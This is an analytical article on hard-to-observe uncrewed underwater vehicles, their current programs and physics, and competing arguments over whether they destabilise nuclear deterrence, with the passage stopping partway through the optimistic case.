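# Hard-to-observe autonomous military systems and strategic stability

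## Uncrewed vessels, hidden deployments and strategic stability

Hard-to-observe autonomous military systems are uncrewed vehicles that a state can deploy where its rivals struggle to see them. The clearest example is the uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), steered by a remote operator or its own software. Australia, Britain, China, Russia and the United States are working on large UUVs. No sailors die if one sinks, though its owner loses money and perhaps secrets.

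Analysts disagree about how uncrewed vessels affect strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. Some expect the vessels to make war more likely, because they might expose the submarines that nuclear deterrence depends on, and because a government may take risks with them that it would not take with a crewed vessel. Others expect them to make relations more stable or to have little effect. Still others think the outcome depends on the rules that rivals agree on. All three positions draw on older ideas about nuclear weapons and on the physics of seawater.

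### Second strike and stability

Second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If a state keeps all its nuclear missiles in fifty silos and its rival knows where every silo is, a rival with enough accurate warheads could hope to destroy the whole force within an hour and face no retaliation. If some of the missiles are instead on a submarine at sea, the attack on the silos may go just as well, but the attacker must expect retaliation from the submarine. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about deterrence, cared most about this difference. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* reproduces a passage in which he distinguishes a world where either side can obliterate the other from one where both can do so "no matter who strikes first".

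A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles and survives by hiding. Hiding works because the area where the submarine could be grows quickly after an attacker loses track of it. A submarine moving quietly at 9 km/h can be anywhere within about 220 km of its last known position a day later, an area of some 150,000 square kilometres. After a week, the area exceeds 7 million square kilometres, nearly the size of Australia. An attacker has to repeat the search for every submarine it loses track of. Britain relies on this concealment for its entire nuclear force, which is carried by four such submarines, and has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol continuously since 1969.

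To defeat a force of this kind, a rival would need to find and track all its missile submarines and be able to destroy them at about the same moment, a task called strategic anti-submarine warfare. In the Cold War, the main tool for this was the attack submarine (SSN), a nuclear-powered boat that hunts ships and other submarines. SSNs are expensive and few. UUVs cause concern because a navy might one day buy hundreds of them to hunt submarines, since they are cheaper than SSNs.

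Strategic stability has two parts. The first, crisis stability, means that neither side gains by striking first once a confrontation has begun. If a leader's radars report incoming missiles during a standoff but the country's submarines are safe, waiting ten minutes to learn whether the report is false carries little risk, because the submarines can still retaliate afterwards. A leader who believes that a rival is trailing every submarine faces a harder choice, since they may soon be destroyed. Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, defined stability as each nation believing that the harm from striking first would outweigh the advantage.

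Arms-race stability means that neither side has much reason to build new arms in response to the other's. Suppose one state fields fifty vehicles that can follow submarines. Its rival, which has four missile submarines, orders four more and puts extra missiles on trucks. The first state now counts more warheads pointed at it and buys another fifty vehicles, although neither state planned an attack. Arms-race stability can also conflict with crisis stability. The rival's extra submarines improve crisis stability by making its second strike more secure, but they also give the first state a reason to build more arms.

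### Five things a rival may or may not know

Observability is how much a rival can learn about a system. It covers five separate facts: that the system exists and in what numbers, where it is, whose it is, what it carries, and what its orders are, including how much it may decide for itself. People often treat these as a single quality, "stealth", which obscures the fact that a rival may know a great deal about a weapon and still lack the one fact that matters.

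| | Existence and numbers | Location | Owner | Payload | Orders and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Satellites photograph the construction | Fixed | Obvious, since it sits on its owner's soil | Missile type usually clear; warhead count, or whether the silo is full, less so | Targets secret; people must order the launch |
| Surveillance drone | Usually public | Radar can follow most types | Usually clear from base, route or wreckage | Partly clear from shape and radio emissions | Task open to guesswork; operators normally stay in contact |
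| Crewed submarine | Visible in port | Hidden once at sea | Few navies own them, and each class has a typical sound | Weapon types clear, exact load secret | Orders secret; a captain aboard takes the decisions |
| UUV | Partly public | Hidden, sometimes even before launch | Open to doubt | Can change with each mission | Secret, and much of the answer lies in software |

Crewed submarines and UUVs have similar entries in the second column, but a rival can count crewed submarines more easily. A missile submarine is over a hundred metres long, takes years to build and returns to one of a handful of bases, so a rival can count the fleet even if it cannot find the boats at sea. Australia's Ghost Shark, a 12-metre UUV from the American company Anduril, is much harder to count. In September 2025 the defence minister, Richard Marles, announced that the navy would buy "dozens" but declined to give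 the number, citing the vehicle's stealth (Australian Department of Defence, *Press Conference, Sydney*, 2025). Seven weeks later the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, said that the craft fits in a standard shipping container and can be launched from a wharf. Any container near the Australian coast could therefore hold one, which Conroy called "an important deterrence factor" (Australian Department of Defence, *Ghost Shark and AUKUS*, 2025).

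Conroy's remark suggests that owners don't want to hide everything about these systems. Australia advertises that the vehicle exists but hides its location, because the vehicle can only deter adversaries who know about it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sees China benefiting in a similar way. In *China's Undersea Strategy* (2026), his testimony to a US congressional commission, he argued that uncertainty about the "location, payload, and mission" of undersea systems can make competitors cautious.

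UUVs differ most from older weapons in how hard it is to establish who owns them. Attribution, meaning establishing which state is responsible for a vehicle or an act, normally relies on flags, crews, bases and distinctive equipment. A UUV has no crew to question, and lawyers still disagree about whether it counts as a warship. Allies are also deliberately making their vehicles interchangeable. Operators in Australia have steered Britain's Excalibur, and the same craft has since fired an American torpedo. If a vehicle like that were found damaged in a rival's waters, the rival could not tell from the hull alone which state was running the operation.

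### Why water hides things

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs energy from radio waves. A wave's strength falls by 63% over each "skin depth", which in seawater is roughly 250 metres divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. For a medium-wave broadcast at 1 million hertz, this gives 25 centimetres. Satellite navigation signals, which have far higher frequencies, disappear within a few centimetres. Navies reach submerged submarines with very low frequencies, around 20,000 hertz, where the skin depth is nearly 2 metres and a sensitive antenna can pick up a signal perhaps ten or twenty metres down. These transmissions require enormous masts ashore and can convey little text. Submarines can receive them but have no room for a transmitter to reply.

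Light works somewhat better over short distances. A blue-green laser can travel on the order of a hundred metres through very clear ocean water, though it may travel only a few metres through a muddy coastal sea.

That leaves sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. Low frequencies travel furthest because seawater absorbs less of their energy. The loss is about a thousandth of a decibel per kilometre at 100 hertz, around one decibel at 10,000 hertz and tens of decibels at 100,000 hertz (every ten decibels means a tenfold loss of power). A whale or a large ship may be audible across hundreds of kilometres. But low frequencies carry little information, so an underwater message cannot both travel far and carry a lot of data. At 1,000 bits per second, a good rate over several kilometres, a one-megabyte sonar picture takes more than two hours to send. Distance also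 adds delay. A message to a vehicle 150 km away takes 100 seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another 100 seconds.

Sound also bends as it travels through the sea, towards water in which it moves more slowly. Its speed rises by 3 or 4 metres per second for each degree of temperature and by about 1.7 metres per second for every 100 metres of depth. Where the sea cools with depth, sound from a source near the surface curves downwards and leaves a "shadow zone" that little of it reaches, so a microphone a few kilometres away may pick up almost nothing. Further down, rising pressure bends the sound up again, forming a channel that can carry it across an ocean. Waves, bubbles, fish and the seabed also scatter sound. Several copies of one signal arrive at slightly different times and blur each other, and noise from ships, rain and snapping shrimp makes the signal harder to pick out.

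Navies search underwater with passive sonar, which listens for a target's own sound, and active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. Active sonar can detect a silent target, but it also reveals the searcher. Without help from a sound channel, the pulse weakens roughly with the square of the distance in each direction, so the echo weakens roughly with the fourth power. The target needs to detect only the outward pulse, so it can usually hear the searcher well before the searcher hears an echo. A vehicle that sends messages by sound also gives nearby listeners a chance to take a bearing on it.

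Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, then chief of the Australian navy and a submariner, said at the September 2025 press conference that people had been predicting "transparent oceans" for the 31 years since he qualified, with little result. He called the undersea "the most opaque environment on the planet", according to the Australian Department of Defence transcript. Hammond was presenting a new stealthy vehicle, which gave him a reason to sound confident, but physics supports his view, at least as a starting point. Whether better sensors and large numbers of vehicles could make missile submarines easier to detect is disputed.

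### Contact, remote control and autonomy

An aerial drone can send video to its operator all day, but every way a UUV can communicate has a drawback. It can raise a mast, but radar may spot the mast and a rival may intercept its radio emissions. It can also float a buoy, or send sound to a nearby ship or relay. Otherwise it must stay quiet and follow the instructions it already has. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on the "basic problems of physics" that limit how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with a distant UUV. In the same article, Morgan Bazilian of the Colorado School of Mines says that a vehicle that must go far and stay quiet therefore needs software that can manage with limited contact.

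Navigation has the same effect. A submerged vehicle has no satellite signal, so it estimates its position from its own motion, and the error grows as it travels. An error of 0.1% of the distance travelled puts it 1.6 km off after 1,600 km. It must surface for a satellite fix, match the seabed against a stored map, or continue without knowing exactly where it is.

A vehicle on a long, hidden mission therefore needs some autonomy, which is the ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. The degree of autonomy can vary widely. Following a list of waypoints takes little, and steering around an unexpected fishing net takes more. Deciding that a faint noise is a submarine and leaving the planned route to follow it takes much more, and choosing to fire a weapon would take more still. A vehicle can be out of contact for a week and do nothing but follow waypoints.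 An outside observer could not easily tell which of the other actions its owner had permitted.

Remote control differs from autonomy, though press coverage conflates them. In July 2025, operators at a centre in Australia controlled Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away. The Royal Navy (2025) presented this as a test of communication and of allied navies' ability to operate each other's vehicles. Its announcement does not describe the link, but radio travels poorly through seawater, so the last stretch must have used something like a buoy, cable, mast or acoustic relay. The trial showed that someone on the other side of the world can direct such a craft while connected to it, but not how the craft behaves without a connection.

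The distinction matters for crisis stability. If a confrontation starts after a vehicle's last contact, the vehicle keeps following orders written before the crisis, and its government may be unable to recall it until the next scheduled check-in.

### What navies have at the end of 2026

The table gives published figures for the large vehicles. Those for Orca, Ghost Shark and the Chinese craft come from Horowitz, except Ghost Shark's payload, which comes from the Australian announcement of October 2026. Horowitz warns that public information is scarce and that conclusions from it are tentative.

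| Vehicle | Size | Speed | Range | Payload | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (United States) | 26 m long, 2.6 m across | 15 km/h | 12,000 km | Mines, sensors, possibly strike weapons; no weight given | In development, about five years late |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m long, 2–3 m across | 13 km/h | 1,600 km | Up to 12 mines, or aerial drones, or supplies | Deliveries under way |
| 40-metre craft, two designs (China) | 40 m long, 2–3 m across | 37 km/h (claimed) | 18,500 km | Torpedoes, mines, smaller UUVs (expected) | Sea tests since 2025 |
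| AJX-002 (China) | 17–20 m long | Up to 56 km/h (estimate) | At least 1,850 km (estimate) | Mines, torpedoes or sensors (estimate) | On parade, September 2025 |
| HSU-100 (China) | Similar length, wider body | No figure | No figure | Probably sensors | On parade, September 2025 |
| Excalibur (Britain) | 12 m long, 2 m across, 19 tonnes | No figure | No figure | One heavyweight torpedo in a trial | Experimental |

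The ranges in the table may not be achievable at the listed speeds, because the power a hull needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, and the energy per kilometre with the square. If the Chinese craft can travel 18,500 km at 9 km/h, it would manage only about 1,100 km at the claimed 37 km/h. At 9 km/h, the full voyage would take just over twelve weeks. Even at the speeds in the table, Orca would need a month to cover its full range, and Ghost Shark five days. These vessels are slow, and better suited to waiting and watching than to pursuit.

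**Orca** has the longest history of trouble. According to O'Connor, the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, found in July 2026 that repeated setbacks had delayed Boeing's vehicle by around five years. Jones told the magazine that the United States "has no major operational program for large-scale UUVs", and blamed a habit of stopping and restarting such projects. The Pentagon had already turned to a second supplier. Anduril announced in March 2026 that it had been selected to build another extra-large vehicle for the navy.

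**Ghost Shark** is further along, with a contract worth A$1.7 billion and a factory in Sydney. On 19 October 2026 Conroy said that the government had approved three payloads after secret trials. *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (eNCA, 2026) lists them as up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and Altius aerial drones that can scout or strike. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, wrote that officials had until then been "furtive" about the vehicle's use. The written press release was vaguer than the minister's remarks. Luck (2026), in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, noted that it did not specify what the navy would fit to which vehicle.

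The best public evidence of the Ghost Shark's performance is a video, analysed by Newdick and Rogoway (2026) in *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*, in which the craft launches aerial drones from a 12-tube launcher and raises two masts. The video shows that the launcher and masts work, but not that the craft can carry out a patrol. The first vehicle entered acceptance testing in early 2026, which the anonymous naval newsletter Ghost Fleet Journal (2026), in *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential*, rightly notes is a different stage from readiness for operations.

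Public claims about the Ghost Shark's range are hard to reconcile with the published outside estimate of 1,600 km, which would not take it from Sydney to New Zealand. Anduril's Australian chief executive says the vehicle goes "a very, very long way", and ministers speak of strikes at extremely long distances from the continent. Either the estimate is too low, or ships or transport aircraft would carry the vehicle part of the way, which Hammond said both could do. When a journalist asked whether earlier problems with stealth, speed and range had gone away, Marles answered "Yes" without elaborating.

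The test of **Excalibur** is the most carefully described. The Plymouth company MSubs built the experimental vessel, and the Royal Navy received it in December 2025, according to Barton's *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*, or in January 2026, according to other accounts. On 13 September 2026, at a test range in Scotland, it launched an American Mk 48, a heavyweight torpedo that submarines use against ships and other submarines. Britain and the United States say neither had fired such a weapon from an uncrewed underwater craft before. The torpedo weighs 1.7 tonnes, according to Szondy's *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (2026). That is close to a tenth of Excalibur's displacement, so a craft of this size could not carry many.

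The test proved less than the headlines implied. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) explains that it used an exercise torpedo and that the work concentrated on the mechanical, electrical and software connections between weapon and vehicle. The published accounts do not describe Excalibur finding a target or choosing to fire. The next project, Cutlass, will cover command arrangements and tactics using a different Anduril vehicle, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). Ukraine had already used an armed UUV, the "Sub Sea Baby" drone, to attack a Russian submarine in the Black Sea in December 2025, a precedent that *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) mentions alongside the Scottish trial.

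**China** has the largest vehicles, but they are the least documented. Horowitz describes two competing designs of about 40 metres, over a third the length of a Chinese attack submarine, which were in testing in the South China Sea by autumn 2025. The United States has nothing comparable under way. Sources differ even on basic facts. Horowitz states that at least one of the 40-metre craft appeared in Beijing's military parade of 3 September 2025, while O'Connor lists only the smaller AJX-002 and HSU-100. The AJX-002's range is inferred from its length, and the HSU-100's surveillance role from its wide body and twin retractable masts.

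Shipyards provide a little more evidence. In September 2026, *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (Sutton, 2026) identified a new vessel as probably the first ship in the world designed to deploy submarine drones, and as part of an "undeclared" Chinese effort to field full-sized uncrewed submarines. A month later, *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026) reported a smaller version from a yard in Guangzhou. A government does not usually build two specialised ships for vehicles it does not intend to use, which makes a pure bluff less likely. Some of what China has displayed may still not work. Jones says there is "no real way to know" whether the paraded vehicles are operational "or a form of misdirection".

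Other states are following. Saab built its Swedish demonstrator in under a year, and the vehicle had passed its first sea trials by October 2026, according to *Saab completes secret sea trials for its new autonomous underwater vehicle* (Udinmwen, 2026). Russia is taking a different approach with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater weapon. None of the large patrol vehicles in the table has publicly demonstrated that it can find and follow a submarine in the open ocean.

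## The case that hidden uncrewed systems make war more likely

The case that hidden uncrewed vehicles make war more likely combines five claims:

1. Governments send uncrewed vehicles on missions that they would not give to a crew.
2. Rivals struggle to see the vehicles or prove who owns them, so the sender expects to escape the consequences.
3. A state that finds one cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack, and assumes the worst.
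4. A state that fears for its missile submarines sends them to sea, loosens its control over launches or builds more weapons.
5. The sender cannot recall a vehicle that is out of contact, or tell it that a crisis has begun.

Different writers have supplied different parts of this argument. Some worry mostly about provocations at sea, others about the submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

### Why a government might take more risks

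If a navy loses a crewed submarine in a rival's waters, a hundred sailors may be killed or captured, whereas an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) has no crew to lose. Laurel Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, therefore expects owners to "gamble with higher-risk missions" inside a rival's territorial sea and to accept that the rival may intercept the vehicle. Baker, then a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was studying the grey zone, hostile activity that states keep below the level of armed conflict.

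Baker expects the target to become bolder too, since destroying a machine kills nobody. In 2016 China seized an American UUV in contested waters and called it an "unidentified object", while the United States claimed sovereign immunity for it and asked for it back. Seizing a crewed American vessel would have been far more serious. The danger is that one side may consider a vehicle disposable while the other treats an attack on it as an attack on the state.

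But navies have been willing to risk crews on very dangerous missions. In 1985 the U.S. Naval Institute published an essay urging American attack submarines to hunt Soviet missile submarines in their bastions, the defended sea areas near home where a state keeps them. According to the essay, attack submarines could enter these areas "at will". The U.S. Navy openly adopted the idea for wartime in its 1986 Maritime Strategy.

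The claim about crews is more convincing as a claim about how often such missions happen. Tom Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, gives figures that add up to 96 American attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and those 50 have many other jobs. A navy with dozens of UUVs could watch a rival's base all year without taking any attack submarines off other work. Experiments can help show whether leaders also choose differently because no crew is at risk.

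Deniability gives a government another reason to take risks. Archishman Goswami, writing for the Indian think tank ORF, argues that UUVs suit covert action because a state can cause damage with them and still plausibly deny responsibility. Goswami's best-known examples are weak because nobody has established the article's claim that UUVs carried out the 2022 Nord Stream pipeline explosions. Goswami also describes a case in which secrecy failed when Indonesia intercepted a Chinese UUV and released the seabed data stored on board.

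A sender may also overestimate the value of deniability. A government already in a confrontation with one powerful navy will probably blame that navy for any UUV it finds, even without proof of ownership. If it blames the wrong state, Baker warns, the conflict could spread to countries that had no part in it. Baker also points out that patience can run out gradually. A victim may tolerate ten intrusions and respond violently to the eleventh, and the sender can't know beforehand which one will provoke that response.

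### Why the target might assume the worst

If a coastguard finds a UUV outside a naval base, it may not be able to tell whether the vehicle was mapping the seabed, recording passing ships, or preparing a place to lay mines. The same microphones can be used for spying or for hunting, and the coastguard may be unable to read the software that contains the vehicle's orders. In Responsible Statecraft's *Are killer robot boats coming to save us?*, Michael Klare, a peace and security scholar, says Chinese defence officials do not know what a rival's uncrewed vessels are doing, or necessarily where they are, so "they have to assume the worst".

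Klare's claim doesn't always hold. States expect to be spied on, and Baker lists surveillance by uncrewed craft as something rivals may come to tolerate. The claim is more plausible in a crisis, when wrongly dismissing a threat is much more dangerous.

The Chinese–Soviet border conflict of 1969 offers some support for this case. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes it in an essay that the magazine Majalla republished as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*. Chinese leaders became convinced three times that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent, and once suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators was carrying nuclear weapons. They put their own nuclear forces on alert. Archives later showed that Moscow had never intended to attack. However, Moscow had been making thinly veiled nuclear threats, which are much stronger grounds for alarm than a drone found in a net.

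### Why fear for missile submarines is dangerous

James Clay Moltz, a researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues in *Submarine and Autonomous Vessel Proliferation* (2012) that people misremember the Cold War at sea as naturally stable. He describes a standard account in which submarines had long-range missiles, rivals could not find them, and nobody exported the technology. The superpowers took decades to meet even the first of these conditions. America's Polaris missile of the 1960s initially had a range of 1,200 miles, and likely Soviet targets were at least 750 miles inland, so the submarines had to patrol near hostile coasts. Until the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had no missile that could strike from a safe distance, so its submarines had to operate within reach of American defences, which increased the incentive to fire early in a crisis.

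Moltz expects these conditions to weaken again. Newer nuclear powers may have a single missile submarine at sea, carrying short-range missiles. The United States once spread its missile submarines across about half a dozen locations but now bases them at two, and a rival could station autonomous trackers outside both. Moltz's main example was an American project for an uncrewed surface vessel that would follow a submarine continuously with active sonar. He thought other states would have similar craft within 20 to 30 years. Sullivan (2026) counts eight extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicles in Beijing's September 2025 parade, though none is publicly known to have tracked a submarine.

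*Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* (Baker, 2024), written for the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American think tank, applies to submarines two worries that analysts usually have about land-based missiles. These are "use it or lose it", the pressure to fire a weapon before an enemy destroys it, and launch on warning, firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack, without waiting to confirm it. Baker adds that a state with much better underwater surveillance than its rival might see a case for attacking first.

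Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, gives the most detailed account of how a worried government might react. *Tides of Change* (Zhao 2018) considers a China that doubts whether it can communicate with its submarines in wartime. China could keep tight central control and risk being unable to order retaliation. Or it could authorise crews in advance to launch in certain circumstances, which would make retaliation more certain but increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Zhao also thinks pressure on China's submarines could lead it to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If it did, its rivals would have a stronger motive to hunt the submarines.

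Other reactions would play out over years. Sylvia Mishra, in *Could unmanned underwater vehicles undermine nuclear deterrence?*, predicts that swarms of UUVs will start an underwater arms race, though she accepts that the technology needs time to mature. Zhao expects China to build more ships and aircraft to protect its submarines, and neighbouring states to see this buildup as a bid to dominate the region. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation*, such competition raises the risk of nuclear war indirectly, by making a conflict more likely and measures to reduce risk harder to carry out.

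The Soviet Union is the main historical example of a state that feared for its missile submarines. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security 1970 to 1985* (Perse, 1986) notes that American defence officials often said the Soviets expected Western forces to attack these submarines. The Soviet navy responded by keeping them in bastions and assigning other forces to guard them. The Soviet Union lived with the threat for years without starting a war, which suggests that a state can adapt to such fears in peacetime, but nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have behaved once fighting had started.

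### Inadvertent escalation

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, studied inadvertent escalation in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) and *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). It occurs when conventional military operations threaten an opponent's nuclear forces and so create pressure to use nuclear weapons, although neither side set out to start a nuclear war. Unlike an accident, such as one caused by a faulty warning system, it can happen even when everyone carries out their orders correctly.

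Posen's main naval example was the American plan to attack Soviet missile submarines with conventional weapons. Its supporters hoped the threat would deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and keep Soviet attack submarines busy guarding the missile submarines. In an interview with Dmitry Filipoff, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen said the Soviets might have seen the sinkings as the start of a campaign to destroy their nuclear forces. They might then have used a few nuclear weapons as a warning to stop.

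Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, applied the idea to a war between China and the United States. Her later essay in Majalla describes how an American campaign against Chinese attack submarines could endanger missile submarines that the United States did not intend to attack. Both types use the same transmitters on shore, so destroying those would cut the missile submarines off from Beijing. Attack submarines also protect missile submarines, which would be easier to sink without them. In a noisy place like the Taiwan Strait, an American crew might mistake one type for the other. China had four missile submarines when Talmadge wrote, so two such mistakes would have destroyed half the force.

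All of this could happen without uncrewed vehicles. They would add to the risk if they brought more foreign equipment close to missile submarines, or if they stayed there after their owners wanted to withdraw them.

### Vehicles that nobody can recall

Even when a crewed submarine stays silent for weeks on a secret mission, it can listen for very-low-frequency broadcasts, and its captain can notice that patrols have doubled and decide to leave. A UUV without a suitable receiver can leave early only if its software recognises a reason to. Baker (2025) notes that a proportionate response depends on an up-to-date understanding of an adversary's intentions, which a fully autonomous vehicle may not have.

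The state that sent the vehicle may also know little about it. Baker estimates that analysts may wait anywhere from days to many months for a vehicle's data, or to discover that somebody has tampered with it. If a rival's defence minister called during a crisis to ask whether any UUVs were near a certain base, the state might truthfully be able to say only that one should be about 30 km away, if it is still working and its navigation has not drifted. This would be unlikely to reassure the rival. Zhao adds that hostile forces need to communicate to avoid incidents when uncrewed systems are present, and a submerged vehicle cannot answer a warning as a ship's captain can.

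Engineers can reduce the problem by programming a vehicle to go home on a fixed date, to leave if it misses a scheduled message, or to withdraw when it detects active sonar. But a government may not want these safeguards, because a vehicle that leaves at the first sign of trouble stops collecting intelligence just when the government wants it most.

### A UUV in a bastion

A hypothetical case shows how these claims could combine. The United States sends an uncrewed underwater vehicle to the approaches of a Chinese naval base in the South China Sea, where China operates missile submarines. The vehicle is programmed to record attack submarines as they leave port and to surface every ten days for new instructions. Three days after the vehicle's last contact, China blockades Taiwan. Washington decides to keep its forces away from China's missile submarines, but cannot send the vehicle new instructions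 for another week.

Two days into the blockade, a Chinese patrol boat hauls up the UUV in a net. Its memory contains recordings of every submarine that used the channel, including two missile submarines. Washington says, truthfully, that it was only watching attack submarines, but Beijing cannot confirm this. The recordings would also help someone hunting missile submarines, regardless of why they were made. Chinese officers must also consider how many other vehicles they have not found.

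Beijing now worries that satellites can see its missile submarines still in port and missiles can hit them, so it sends them to sea with escorts. This should help stability by making the submarines harder to destroy, but American analysts see them leaving and wonder whether China is preparing a nuclear strike. American commanders also have a reason to hurry, because a missile submarine is much easier to find if an attack submarine can trail it as it leaves port. Posen feared that this advantage would lead the US Navy to push for rushing attack submarines into the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, during a Cold War crisis. A similar rush into the South China Sea would appear to confirm Beijing's suspicions about the UUV.

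The Chinese escorts then start attacking suspicious sonar contacts, one of which is a crewed American submarine. Its crew fires back and sinks a Chinese missile submarine, mistaking it for an attack submarine. China's leaders must decide whether the sinking was a mistake or the start of an American campaign to destroy their nuclear deterrent.

Beijing could have stopped this by treating the UUV as ordinary spying, or Washington could have stopped it by holding its attack submarines back, as Posen recommended in the 1980s. A crewed submarine discovered in the same place might have started a similar sequence. The UUV makes the story more likely mainly because it was cheap enough to send on a routine watch and was out of contact when Washington changed its mind.

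### How far the claims depend on one another

The claims about crews and deniability are independent. Either, if true, would be enough to make a government send more missions, and so would low cost. More missions raise the total risk. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one mission in 50 ends with a rival finding the vehicle near its missile submarines during a crisis. In a quarter of those cases the rival concludes that a hunt is under way, and in a fifth of those it reacts in a way that alarms the sender. Each mission then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a dangerous exchange. If the missions are independent, the chance of at least one such exchange in a year is about 1% with ten missions and about 18% with 200.

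If governments behave no differently when systems are uncrewed, deniable, or cheap, the number of missions stays near ten and the added danger mostly disappears. Even with 200 missions, a crisis can't start this way if rivals always accept that a captured vehicle was only spying. The argument therefore depends more on how the target interprets a mission than on how bold the sender is.

That interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the claim about concealment. A vehicle that nobody finds cannot provoke anyone, so better stealth might prevent some incidents. Both claims can be true if senders are overconfident and rivals sometimes find the vehicles, or if rivals become afraid simply because they know such vehicles exist.

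Fear of that kind could start an arms race without any incident. A government that believes UUVs may one day be able to follow its missile submarines might order more missiles, even if its rival is cautious and keeps in constant contact with every vehicle. If UUVs cannot follow the submarines, and governments come to understand this, both the arms race and the panic over a captured UUV become much less likely. Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them.

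Difficulty in recalling vehicles does little harm alone, but it makes other dangers worse. A vehicle out of contact in an empty stretch of ocean threatens nobody. If owners could always recall their vehicles, they could remove some before a rival found them, though the rival might still doubt that all of them had gone.

Even if all five claims are true, a frightened government still has to decide to use nuclear weapons, and critics think this very unlikely. Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, replied to Talmadge on the website of Arcanum, a consultancy. He argued that it is possible to tell missile submarines from other types, and that Chinese leaders would not launch a nuclear attack over one mistaken sinking but would wait to see whether a sustained campaign followed. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, published in the journal International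 Security, examines three routes to nuclear use: "use it or lose it" pressure, an unauthorised or accidental launch, and an attempt to limit damage by striking first. It concludes that the overall risk is extremely low.

Talmadge also considers the risk low in absolute terms, but higher than most policymakers believe. She disagrees with Blair largely about what leaders would know. Blair argues that leaders can wait because they can tell an isolated loss from a campaign, while Talmadge argues that they may have lost contact with their submarines and cannot be sure how many are left.

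## The case that these systems steady relations or change little

Blair expects leaders to wait after a single loss at sea. Other writers think uncrewed vessels give governments extra reasons to wait. Some cite the absence of a crew, while others cite the advantage of defending waters close to home, an attacker's fear of what might be underwater, or the deterrent effect of constant surveillance. More sceptical writers expect the vessels to make existing navies somewhat better at what they already do.

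### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, agrees with Baker that governments will send uncrewed systems where they would not send people, but expects the resulting incidents to stay small. A government that would hesitate to kill a foreign pilot can shoot down a drone. The sender then has no deaths to avenge and no prisoner to recover, so it faces little pressure to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint". Drones add rungs to the escalation ladder, the series of increasingly serious steps between a dispute and a war, because shooting one down is more forceful than a diplomatic protest but much less serious than killing somebody.

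Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, reports Lin-Greenberg's favourite counterfactual. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks that if the plane had been a drone, Moscow would have been too embarrassed to admit the intrusion, Washington would have ignored the incident, and the summit would probably have gone ahead. That may be right, but Khrushchev also displayed the wreckage in Moscow, and a leader who wanted a public quarrel could do the same with a downed drone.

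Lin-Greenberg also warns of a "moral hazard" in which leaders who think drones are cheap may start more confrontations. Restraint therefore lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk per mission by a larger factor than missions increase. In the earlier made-up example, missions rose from ten a year to 200, so the risk per mission would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 20,000. Lin-Greenberg has run wargames to see whether players hold back.

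The absence of deaths is most reassuring after ordinary incidents, such as a collision or a vehicle getting caught in a fishing net. It does little to reassure a government that finds an uncrewed underwater vehicle near its missile submarine base, because that government is worried about its nuclear deterrent.

### The advantage of being close to home

Stefanick's optimism about missile submarines rests largely on geography. Suppose China wants to protect its submarines in the Yellow Sea and the United States wants to find them. Chinese UUVs can leave from a nearby port, recharge at stations in the area and report to shore by cable. They can be useful even if they are heard. American UUVs have to stay hidden, run on the energy they carry and operate without help among currents, nets and decoys. Stefanick thinks that for roughly the same money, China could keep far more vehicles guarding its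 submarines than the United States and its allies could keep hunting them.

Searching also exposes the searcher. While an attack submarine looks for a missile submarine, the defender's sensors are looking for the attack submarine, and whoever succeeds first has a large advantage. If both searches are random and proceed at steady rates, the defender's chance of winning is

a / (a + b)

where a is the rate at which the defender's sensors find intruders and b is the rate at which the intruder finds its target. If the sensors need 20 days on average and the intruder needs 60, the defender wins three times in four. Doubling the number of sensors cuts the 20 days to 10 and raises the defender's chance to about 86%.

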